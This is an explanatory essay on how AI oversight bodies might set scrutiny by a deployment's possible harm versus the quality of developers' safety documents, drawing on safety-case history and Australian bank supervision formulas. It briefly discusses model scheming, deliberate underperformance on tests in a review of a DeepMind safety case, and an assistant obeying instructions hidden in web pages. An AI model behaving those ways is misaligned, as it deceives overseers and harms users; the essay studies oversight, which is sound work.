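# Setting AI Oversight Intensity by Deployment Consequence Instead of Documentation Quality

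## Who decides how closely to examine an AI system, and on what basis

AI oversight means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, for risks to other people. Government bodies, outside auditors and research groups do some of it, and developers do a great deal of it themselves. None of them can examine every system equally closely. Oversight intensity is how much scrutiny one system or company gets: how many hours reviewers spend on it, how often they return, what evidence they may see, and whether they run their own tests.

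Scrutiny is limited, so reviewers have to decide which AI systems to examine first. They can start with the systems that could do the most harm or with those whose developers have submitted the weakest safety documents. Financial supervisors have faced much the same choice with banks and insurers for over two decades, and much of the evidence comes from them.

### Developers, supervisors and testers

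*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. An older definition, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), was based on danger instead of relative performance. It defined a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anyone can compare models' performance on public benchmarks, but someone usually has to examine a model to know whether it is dangerous.

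A supervisor is a public official or body with continuing access to a firm's information and discretion over how to act on it. The model is banking supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills writes that bank supervisors may read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, evaluate a product before it reaches the market, and demand changes when they see something worrying.

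Few of the public bodies that examine frontier AI have powers like these. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, and companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The British and American testing bodies rely on voluntary access, which gives developers a large say in how closely anyone examines their systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

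### Why scrutiny is scarce

The public bodies that examine AI systems are small. Stan put the EU's evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission's own figure is over 40 people in a safety unit, within an office of more than 140, according to a parliamentary reply cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The American centre, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent head.

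The American centre currently has about $15 million in funding, including a loan. The think tank IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The better-funded British institute, AISI, had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, by its own count, but developers constantly release new versions, and each may behave differently from the last.

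Pay explains only part of the shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that job postings at the office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. The work is also slow, even for skilled evaluators. A model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, so evaluators have to try different set-ups before they know what it can do. IFP adds that they must read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, partly to find out whether the model failed a question because it lacked the ability or because the question was flawed.

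### What more scrutiny consists of

Closer scrutiny of an AI system can mean several things. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. A reviewer may have plenty of one and almost none of another.

Evaluators may have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, they can only enter queries and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings or retrain it on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter everything. Deeper access matters because queries can cover only a small part of the possible inputs, so they may miss a dangerous ability.

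Information includes what the training data contained, how the company ran its own tests and which safeguards are in place. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems.

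Frequency and staffing also belong on the list. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that draws on banking and nuclear power, describes supervision that combines regular reports and routine meetings with occasional deep examinations of a single topic. Large banks send some reports daily. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in total. At that ratio, the EU's entire evaluation unit could supervise about two AI developers.

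Brundage and colleagues put these ingredients together into four levels of audit, with cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to one system; some internal information; key staff on governance | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; full safety documents; past incidents; staff across several teams | $1 million or more |
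| High | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended the lowest level as a floor for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. At these prices, the American centre's whole $15 million would buy about fifteen moderate audits.

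The depth of an examination also determines how thoroughly auditors check the company's documents. At the limited level, they take the company's statements largely at face value. At the moderate level, they reproduce some of the company's tests and verify most of its safety argument.

### Coverage, depth and permission

People debating AI regulation often treat three decisions as one: whether a rule covers a system, how closely reviewers examine it, and whether its developer may deploy it.

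A rule applies to a developer or model based on a trigger, which is a measurable fact such as training compute or revenue. The choice of trigger is contested. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to cover large developers as companies, on the grounds that individual models and uses make poor targets. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends applying several criteria to whole systems, because any single threshold will miss something.

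In the United States, Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before the first outside partners receive it. The threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot check where it falls. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 2026.

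The depth of examination can vary a good deal among covered systems. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office used its power to demand information from makers of general-purpose models for the first time, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It put additional questions to those whose models fall into the AI Act's "systemic risk" class. A model's class therefore determined how much its provider had to answer.

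The people who examine an AI system may not be the ones who decide whether it can be used. The American centre, CAISI, appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government forced them offline. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it played a peripheral part in that decision, which emerged from a contest among senior officials and business leaders. In Europe, the Commission can both evaluate a model and restrict its access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

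The dispute over consequence and documentation is about how closely reviewers should examine a system. A developer with an impressive safety record may well deserve permission to deploy, but it doesn't follow that reviewers should have looked less closely before granting it. Close examination also doesn't imply an accusation. When the Federal Reserve assigned 20 people to a bank, the reason was not that it suspected the bank of wrongdoing.

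### Consequence, probability and paperwork

Deployment consequence is the harm that could follow if a system, used or released in a given way, failed or was misused. Probability is how likely that harm is. Many frameworks combine the two. For instance, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes setting the level of human oversight partly by "decision consequence", in which it includes the chance of an error and the chance of catching it in time.

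Estimates of the probability of harm depend heavily on what the developer has shown about its tests and safeguards, so a persuasive developer can lower them. It is harder to dispute how many people use a product or which systems it can reach, which is a practical reason to assess consequences separately from probability. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that developers' own safety policies often use a third quantity, capability, as a stand-in for risk. Capability alone leaves out who will use the model and for what.

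Documentation quality is how complete, clear and persuasive a developer's submitted file is, not how safe the system is. The most ambitious document in such a file is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases have known weaknesses, and even a sound one covers only the system and setting the developer chose to describe. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

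### Two systems and one team of reviewers

Suppose a team has 60 working days and two systems to review. Both are invented.

The first system is a general assistant with 200 million users. It reads and sends email, runs code, makes purchases and works inside the systems of thousands of companies. Its developer has submitted an excellent file: a full safety case, test results with error margins, a record of past incidents and a named person responsible for each safeguard. The second transcribes handwritten parish registers for family historians. It has 3,000 users and no access to other software. Its file is eleven pages long, describes an earlier version, and mentions tests without giving results.

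A team that ranks systems by the quality of their documentation will spend most of its time on the transcriber. It will find real faults there, since a company that cannot produce its test results may never have run the tests. If those faults aren't fixed, some people will get an ancestor's name wrong. If the team ranks by possible harm instead, it will spend most of its time on the assistant, where one flaw, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page, could leak private files or misdirect payments at thousands of companies at once.

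Hypothetical numbers show how strong the evidence in the file would have to be to justify the first ranking. Suppose the transcriber has a one-in-four chance each year of a failure that costs $20,000, an expected loss of $5,000. Suppose the assistant, partly because of its good safeguards, has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure that costs $2 billion, an expected loss of $2 million. The assistant's chance of failure would have to be under one in 400,000 for its expected loss to fall below the transcriber's. Reviewers would have to trust a document a great deal to accept such a low figure based on it.

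The team should decide based on how much harm a day of review would prevent. This is a point in favor of reviewing the transcriber, because faults are probably easier to find in a poorly documented system. But removing every one of the transcriber's faults would save $5,000, and the team could save as much by reducing the assistant's risk by a quarter of one percent.

The example is deliberately lopsided, and small products can still need close examination. If the company with the eleven-page file sold software for allocating donor organs, its product might still be small and cheap to run, but a failure could kill people. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* uses organ transplants to make this point about systems that need little computing power. The consequence figures are also guesses, and a team that guesses badly will confidently assign its reviewers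 to the wrong products.

Documentation is still useful. If two assistants have equal reach but one is less thoroughly documented, it is sensible to examine that one first. Reading documentation takes little time compared with weeks of testing, and writing it can make a developer notice that nobody has tested a safeguard. Hardly anyone would tell reviewers to ignore documentation, but people disagree about how far good documentation may reduce the scrutiny that a system's possible harm would otherwise call for, and whether it should reduce that scrutiny at all for some systems.

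## What a well-made safety case does and does not show

Whether good documentation should reduce scrutiny depends on how much it reveals about the system, and the safety case is the best test of that. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. But when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explored the idea, it was still largely unclear what a safety case for an advanced AI system would look like.

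### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a particular setting. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a published template about hacking. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into the narrower claims that the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The writer keeps dividing claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results.

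The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a model fails all 50 exercises in a hacking test. To conclude that it wouldn't help real attackers, the developer must also show that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers gave the model good tools and enough attempts. Writers sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues point out that the hacking template has no argument between the claim about new kinds of attack and the evidence for it.

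A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the hacking test, one defeater is that the same model might pass with better software around it. A careful writer lists the defeaters, answers those they can and states how much risk the rest leave. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly asking outsiders to look for flaws too, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

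The hacking template is an "inability" argument, in which the developer tries to show that the system cannot cause the harm. In a "control" argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause it and relies on safeguards. In a "trustworthiness" argument, the developer relies on the system's own good behaviour.

### What a reader can check at a desk

A safety case can be complete, clear, soundly argued and based on true evidence, but it can also have any of these without the others. A reader who has only the file can check some of these qualities much better than others.

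| Quality | What it means | What a desk reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The file covers every hazard that matters | Gaps against a known list, but not hazards that nobody thought of |
| Clarity | The file defines the system, the setting and the terms | Nearly everything |
| Soundness of the argument | The conclusion would follow if the evidence were true | A good deal, with expertise and time |
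| Truth of the evidence | The tests happened as described and the results are right | Very little without the model, the records or the staff |

Checking for completeness can be easy, even without access to the model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's first risk report, which is 104 pages long, leaves out several categories of risk. The commentator suggests adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which a sentence or two might be enough for some of them.

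The truth of the evidence matters most and is the hardest to check. A skilled writer can define every term and fill in every missing heading without changing the system. Results from badly run tests will look the same on the page as results from well-run ones, which is why the more expensive audits described earlier include re-running some of the company's tests.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

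On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems and then a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case for RAF Nimrod XV230 between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. It cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

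In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks neither closed off nor properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. He said the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing the document, and very few knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

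Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", meaning that documenting equipment as safe took priority over making it safe. He found the same habits in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the content was right. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard similar criticism of railway safety cases. A former inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

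The Nimrod accident shows that people will accept a bad safety case if it is thick and reaches the conclusion they expect. They already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The accident doesn't show that a well-made safety case would mislead anyone, because this one was badly made. A careful reader with only the document could have asked why so many risks were still open.

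Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and did not want to abolish them. His review concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with help from front-line staff, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence, among others, has since considered and rejected risk cases.

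### Arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has an objection that applies even to competent safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that when rules prescribe a specific process instead, a company does not choose which information to give the regulator and cannot leave out negative results.

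The regulator may also have this bias. Andrew Rae, another member of the list, summarised Leveson as suggesting that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin (2014), in a reply under the heading *NYTimes*, asked why, if the problem was so big, it didn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. That's a fair challenge, although those engineers also work to detailed rules, as Leveson recommended.

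Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) judged the risk of such bias credible but rejected other criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development.

There is much less evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore oil is dangerous for many reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

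The same dispute has arisen in AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, argues that writing safety cases would damage researchers' judgment because they would be trying to show that a model is safe. He thinks the pressure would be worse at AI companies, which would probably go ahead even if nobody could write a good safety case and would want the document to make them look good. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, which would gather the strongest evidence for and against serious risk, including past incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, without having to reach a verdict. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would comment on the reports.

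Greenblatt also sets out the strongest objection to his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for results that would embarrass them. If a developer has to prove safety, missing evidence counts against going ahead. With a risk report, people may take the same gap to mean there is no compelling case for concern. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he doubts a failed safety case would persuade anyone to take strong action, and he expects an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

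He is pessimistic partly because he doubts that such safety cases are feasible. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he judged that no AI company was likely to achieve security against the most capable states if it needed to within four years. He also judged that it would be hard to gather enough evidence to rule out scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

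Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is right about much current work on AI safety cases but wrong about safety cases in general. They argue that AI researchers usually test a finished model and conclude that it is safe to deploy if they find no serious problem. Aircraft engineers rely both on tests of an engine and on decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. A proper safety case would collect evidence about hazards from the start of development until the system's retirement, which is close to what Greenblatt wants from a risk report.

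This answers his complaint about method better than his complaint about incentives. The Nimrod's safety case came from a sector where the methods were well known, but it was still mostly a paperwork exercise. A company that has already decided to release a model can fill in a better template just to justify that decision.

There are still good reasons to write safety cases. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports that Joshua Clymer, who has written several, expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him consider failures that are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen once many people use a system. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out an implicit argument can expose flaws and make it easier to see what has to change when the evidence changes.

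These benefits go to the people who do the thinking behind a safety case. A senior railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that having consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A reviewer who wants to know whether a developer learned anything from writing a safety case could ask what the team changed in the system while writing it, and talk to the people who made the changes.

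### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, but nobody can be certain of it. Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how confident a reader could be in a small part of the hacking case. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the whole part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

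Confidence in the whole fragment falls quickly as its components become less certain. If each component is 95% certain, confidence in the whole is only about 70%. A full safety case is longer, and with 50 components, each would need to be about 99.9% certain for confidence in the whole case to reach about 95%.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that figures this high would be very hard to justify, particularly for judgments about the future. They also tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models to make the estimates reproducible. Others could then check how someone arrived at a number, but the number could still be wrong.

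The calculation assumes that the whole argument fails if any one step fails. Several different arguments for the same claim could support it more strongly. If two arguments were fully independent and each was 90% likely to hold, the chance that both fail would be only 1%. But arguments about one model, based on tests by one company, are rarely independent. A developer can also make a more modest claim, such as a limit on the probability of damage above a certain cost. That is easier to support than a claim of no risk, but the developer must then admit to more risk.

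Barrett and colleagues still see value in attempting the estimates, because doing so can improve a safety case even when the numbers are unconvincing. They add that readers should demand more confidence when a system is more dangerous. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of danger requires, but frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough.

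### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reasoned that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It argued that its tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this reasoning from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The authors came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The review team's six members had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.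 That adds up to roughly 80 working days, more than the imaginary review team in the previous section had for two systems. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise had to rely on public information.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method meant to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. Together they then examined its scope and logic, wrote their own description of the system, worked out how it might cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They ended by writing three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against parts of the developer's reasoning. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach Leveson had recommended to counter confirmation bias.

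Many of the gaps concerned basic definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Without knowing which, nobody could judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the harm at stake. The reviewers assessed the stakes themselves and concluded that they were high.

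The reviewers also disputed an important premise of DeepMind's argument, that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. They found no case studies or data to support it, and they knew of counter-examples in which accidents caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended trading, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

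The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. It had also listed several defeaters without estimating how much risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

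The reviewers recommended that developers state which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and its setting, and explain how long the conclusion will remain valid. The time limit matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The reviewers advised anyone reviewing a safety case to judge the possible harm for themselves before reading the developer's assessment. They wanted evidence about how the company works as well as tests of the product, and controlled access to confidential material for trusted outsiders. They wrote that how much access reviewers need depends on the stakes of the deployment decision.

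Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers held DeepMind's document to the standard of a release decision, though they could not establish whether anyone had used it for one or whether it was a research exercise. They also praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and found it unusually open about its own weaknesses. The result is more useful here because outsiders found serious gaps even in a clearly written safety case from a leading developer.

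Through careful reading, the reviewers found some of the faults so early that, if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the safety case quickly and asked for more information. But none of the steps they list involved re-running DeepMind's tests, although DeepMind had released them publicly. The review is therefore much stronger evidence about the argument than about whether the results were right.

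### How much a polished file should reassure a reviewer

A calculation with invented figures shows what reviewers can infer from a good file when they haven't checked its evidence. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are seriously unsafe. Before opening any file, a reviewer should put the chance that a given system is unsafe at 10%. Suppose also that 90% of the developers with safe systems submit a polished file, and so do 60% of those with unsafe systems.

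The reviewer will receive 810 polished files for safe systems and 60 for unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a system with a polished file is unsafe:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 6.9%

So the polished file is mildly reassuring. But if cheap AI drafting lets 95% of safe developers and 90% of unsafe ones submit a polished file, seeing one lowers the chance that the developer is unsafe only from 10% to 9.5%.

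| | Before AI drafting | With AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems with a polished file | 90% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems with a polished file | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a system is unsafe, given a polished file | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Chance that a system is unsafe, given a poor file | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| Unsafe systems found by examining only those with poor files | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A poor file is stronger evidence about a system's safety than a polished one. Before AI drafting, a poor file triples the chance that the system is unsafe, so reviewers are right to treat it as a warning. But reviewers who relaxed whenever a file was good, as British supervisors did after forming a good impression of the bank HBOS, would miss 60 of the 100 unsafe systems before AI drafting and 90 with it.

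A safety case is stronger evidence of safety the harder it would be for an unsafe developer to produce. A polished one could lower the estimated chance that a system is unsafe to 1% only if no more than about 8% of unsafe developers could submit one like it. Good prose will never be that hard to produce, but passing a test that outsiders can repeat might be, since an unsafe system would often fail it.

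In this example, even the more reassuring file lowers expected harm by only about a third. That is far too little to offset the 100,000-fold difference in harm between a failure of the general assistant and a failure of the transcriber in the earlier example.

### Safety cases written by AI

The AI-drafting figures are guesses, but researchers are already automating the drafting of safety cases. Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, studied using a language model to write a safety case for a self-driving system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into standard types and offers a reusable template. Such a template can help an honest developer notice something missing, but a careless developer can also have a language model fill it in and submit a file that looks complete.

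Researchers know less about whether language models write good arguments. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a set of slides, lists how researchers have tested them. In four studies, researchers quizzed the models on matters such as notation, although the answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. Other researchers checked whether a model could produce something like an existing human-written example, or compared models and prompts. A model could do well on all of these tests and still write a false safety case for a new system. The tests also don't measure the frequencies that matter most for the Bayes example, which are how often AI drafting would let the developer of an unsafe system submit a convincing file and how often human reviewers would be fooled by it.

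AI can help reviewers too. Safety cases often run to several hundred pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that language models can find and describe some of the faults in them. The models also invent problems and write comments too generic to be of much use.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a different use, in which a language model generates reasons to doubt a safety case and software assesses how good those reasons are. In an earlier study, two human experts made these assessments, and their agreement was low. That makes it hard to tell whether the software works well, because there is no reliable human judgment to compare it with.

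## How financial supervisors combine impact and probability

Banks and insurers also write a great deal about how well they manage their risks, and financial supervisors have to decide how much to reduce oversight when those documents are convincing. Several supervisors make this decision with a rating system. They rate each firm's impact, their term for consequence, by the damage its failure would do to customers and the economy. They also estimate its probability of failure. The two ratings guide how much time supervisors spend on the firm and how forcefully they act.

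The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has published much of the arithmetic behind its ratings. In October 2002 it introduced the Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS) to rate firms, and the Supervisory Oversight and Response System (SOARS) to decide what to do about them. *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services* (Black, 2004) compares APRA with its British and Canadian counterparts. APRA's method of calculating a firm's risk was much like the Canadian one. The Canadians did not rate impact, and APRA took that idea mainly from the British.

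### From scores to a risk of failure

APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) describes the later version of PAIRS. A supervisor began with six kinds of risk: strategy and planning, liquidity, operations, credit, markets and investments, and insurance. The supervisor scored each from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) for inherent risk, the risk before any controls. The supervisor then gave a second score, for management and control, based on how well the firm identified, monitored and limited that risk. The net risk was the simple average of the two scores. A bank that lent heavily to property developers might score 3.0 for inherent credit risk and 2.0 for its controls, so its net credit risk would be 2.5.

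Supervisors gave a single score each to the board, the management team and risk governance (which includes committees, compliance and audit). They then weighted all nine categories by how much each mattered to that firm's business, with the weights adding up to 100%. If credit risk had a weight of 30%, the bank's credit risk score of 2.5 would add 0.75 to its total.

Supervisors then assessed capital support, the money available to absorb losses that the controls failed to prevent. For most firms, existing capital counted for half of this assessment, earnings for a quarter and the ability to raise more capital for a quarter. Supervisors combined net risk and capital support into an overall risk of failure, R, also scored from 0 to 4. The guide does not give the formula for this step.

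The firm's own documents mainly affected its scores for management, governance and control. Supervisors looked at its risk policies, strategic plans, stress tests and audit findings. Black reports that they also visited the firm, considered whether staff followed the policies, and drew on auditors, credit rating agencies, the press and whistleblowers. Supervisors investigated the difference when a rating agency was more pessimistic about a firm than APRA was, but not when the agency was more optimistic.

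Supervisors' opinions of management and controls made up a large share of net risk. If all nine categories have equal weight, the scores for the board, management and risk governance account for a third of the bank's net risk. Controls supply half of each of the other six scores, which adds another third. Only the remaining third depends on how risky the bank's business is.

### The attention formula

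APRA turned R into a probability index by raising it to the fourth power, so R values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give indexes of 1, 16, 81 and 256. The curve roughly matches how steeply default rates rise as credit ratings worsen. APRA equated an R of 2 with a credit rating of BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and an R of 4 with CCC. Black reports that officials also wanted the steep curve to force a tougher response than a supervisor might otherwise have chosen, because they thought people tended to underestimate risks.

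The impact index started from the firm's liabilities or, for a pension trustee, the net assets of the funds it ran. APRA then lowered the score for branches of foreign banks, because they held no retail deposits, and raised it for insurers with a large share of a concentrated market, such as medical indemnity insurance, where customers would struggle to find a replacement. Supervisors could also raise the impact rating of a firm whose failure would do damage out of proportion to its liabilities, but they rarely lowered ratings. The quality of a firm's written risk policy would not affect its impact rating.

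The supervisory attention index was the square root of the two indices multiplied together:

attention = √(impact × probability) ≈ √(impact × R⁴) = √impact × R²

Attention therefore rises with the square root of impact and the square of R. APRA used four impact ratings, from low to extreme. The table applies the formula to a bank with an impact index of 225 (extreme) and a firm with an index of 2.25 (medium).

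| Firm | Impact index | √impact | R | R² | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 225 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 135 |
| The same bank, rated safer | 225 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| The same bank, rated very safe | 225 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Medium firm | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | about 14 |

The bank's impact is so high that, even with an R of 2, it gets more than four times as much attention as the medium firm with an R of 3. But the bank's attention score has fallen by 56%, from 135 to 60, because supervisors think it is less likely to fail.

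If controls have improved, supervisors should welcome that fall, since they can use the time elsewhere. But the formula produces the same fall when only their opinion of the controls has improved. Suppose the bank scores 3 in all nine equally weighted categories, its capital support leaves the result unchanged, and the inherent risk of its business stays the same. If supervisors lower every score for management, governance and controls by half a point, R falls to about 2.67 and attention to 107, a cut of about a fifth. If they lower those scores by a point and a half, attention falls to 60.

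In APRA's published table, the probability index never drops below 1, even for an R of 0.25, so a bank with an impact index of 225 always has an attention score of at least 15. That minimum is low, since the medium firm scores about the same with an R of 3, even though the bank's impact index is a hundred times higher.

Taking the square root keeps firms in the same order but spreads time more evenly among them. Without it, the bank's score would have fallen by 80% when R went from 3 to 2. The score would also have been a hundred times a medium firm's at the same R, instead of ten times.

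APRA's only stated reason for the square root is that impact and probability matter about equally, but there may also be a mathematical one. Suppose the expected loss that remains at a firm is its impact times its probability of failure, divided by the time supervisors spend there. An extra hour then prevents a loss proportional to impact × probability ÷ time². Supervisors prevent the most loss overall when an extra hour would prevent the same amount at every firm, which happens when time is proportional to √(impact × probability). Nobody knows whether supervision reduces losses at that rate. The argument also assumes the probability is known, but supervisors learn much of what they know about it by spending time at the firm.

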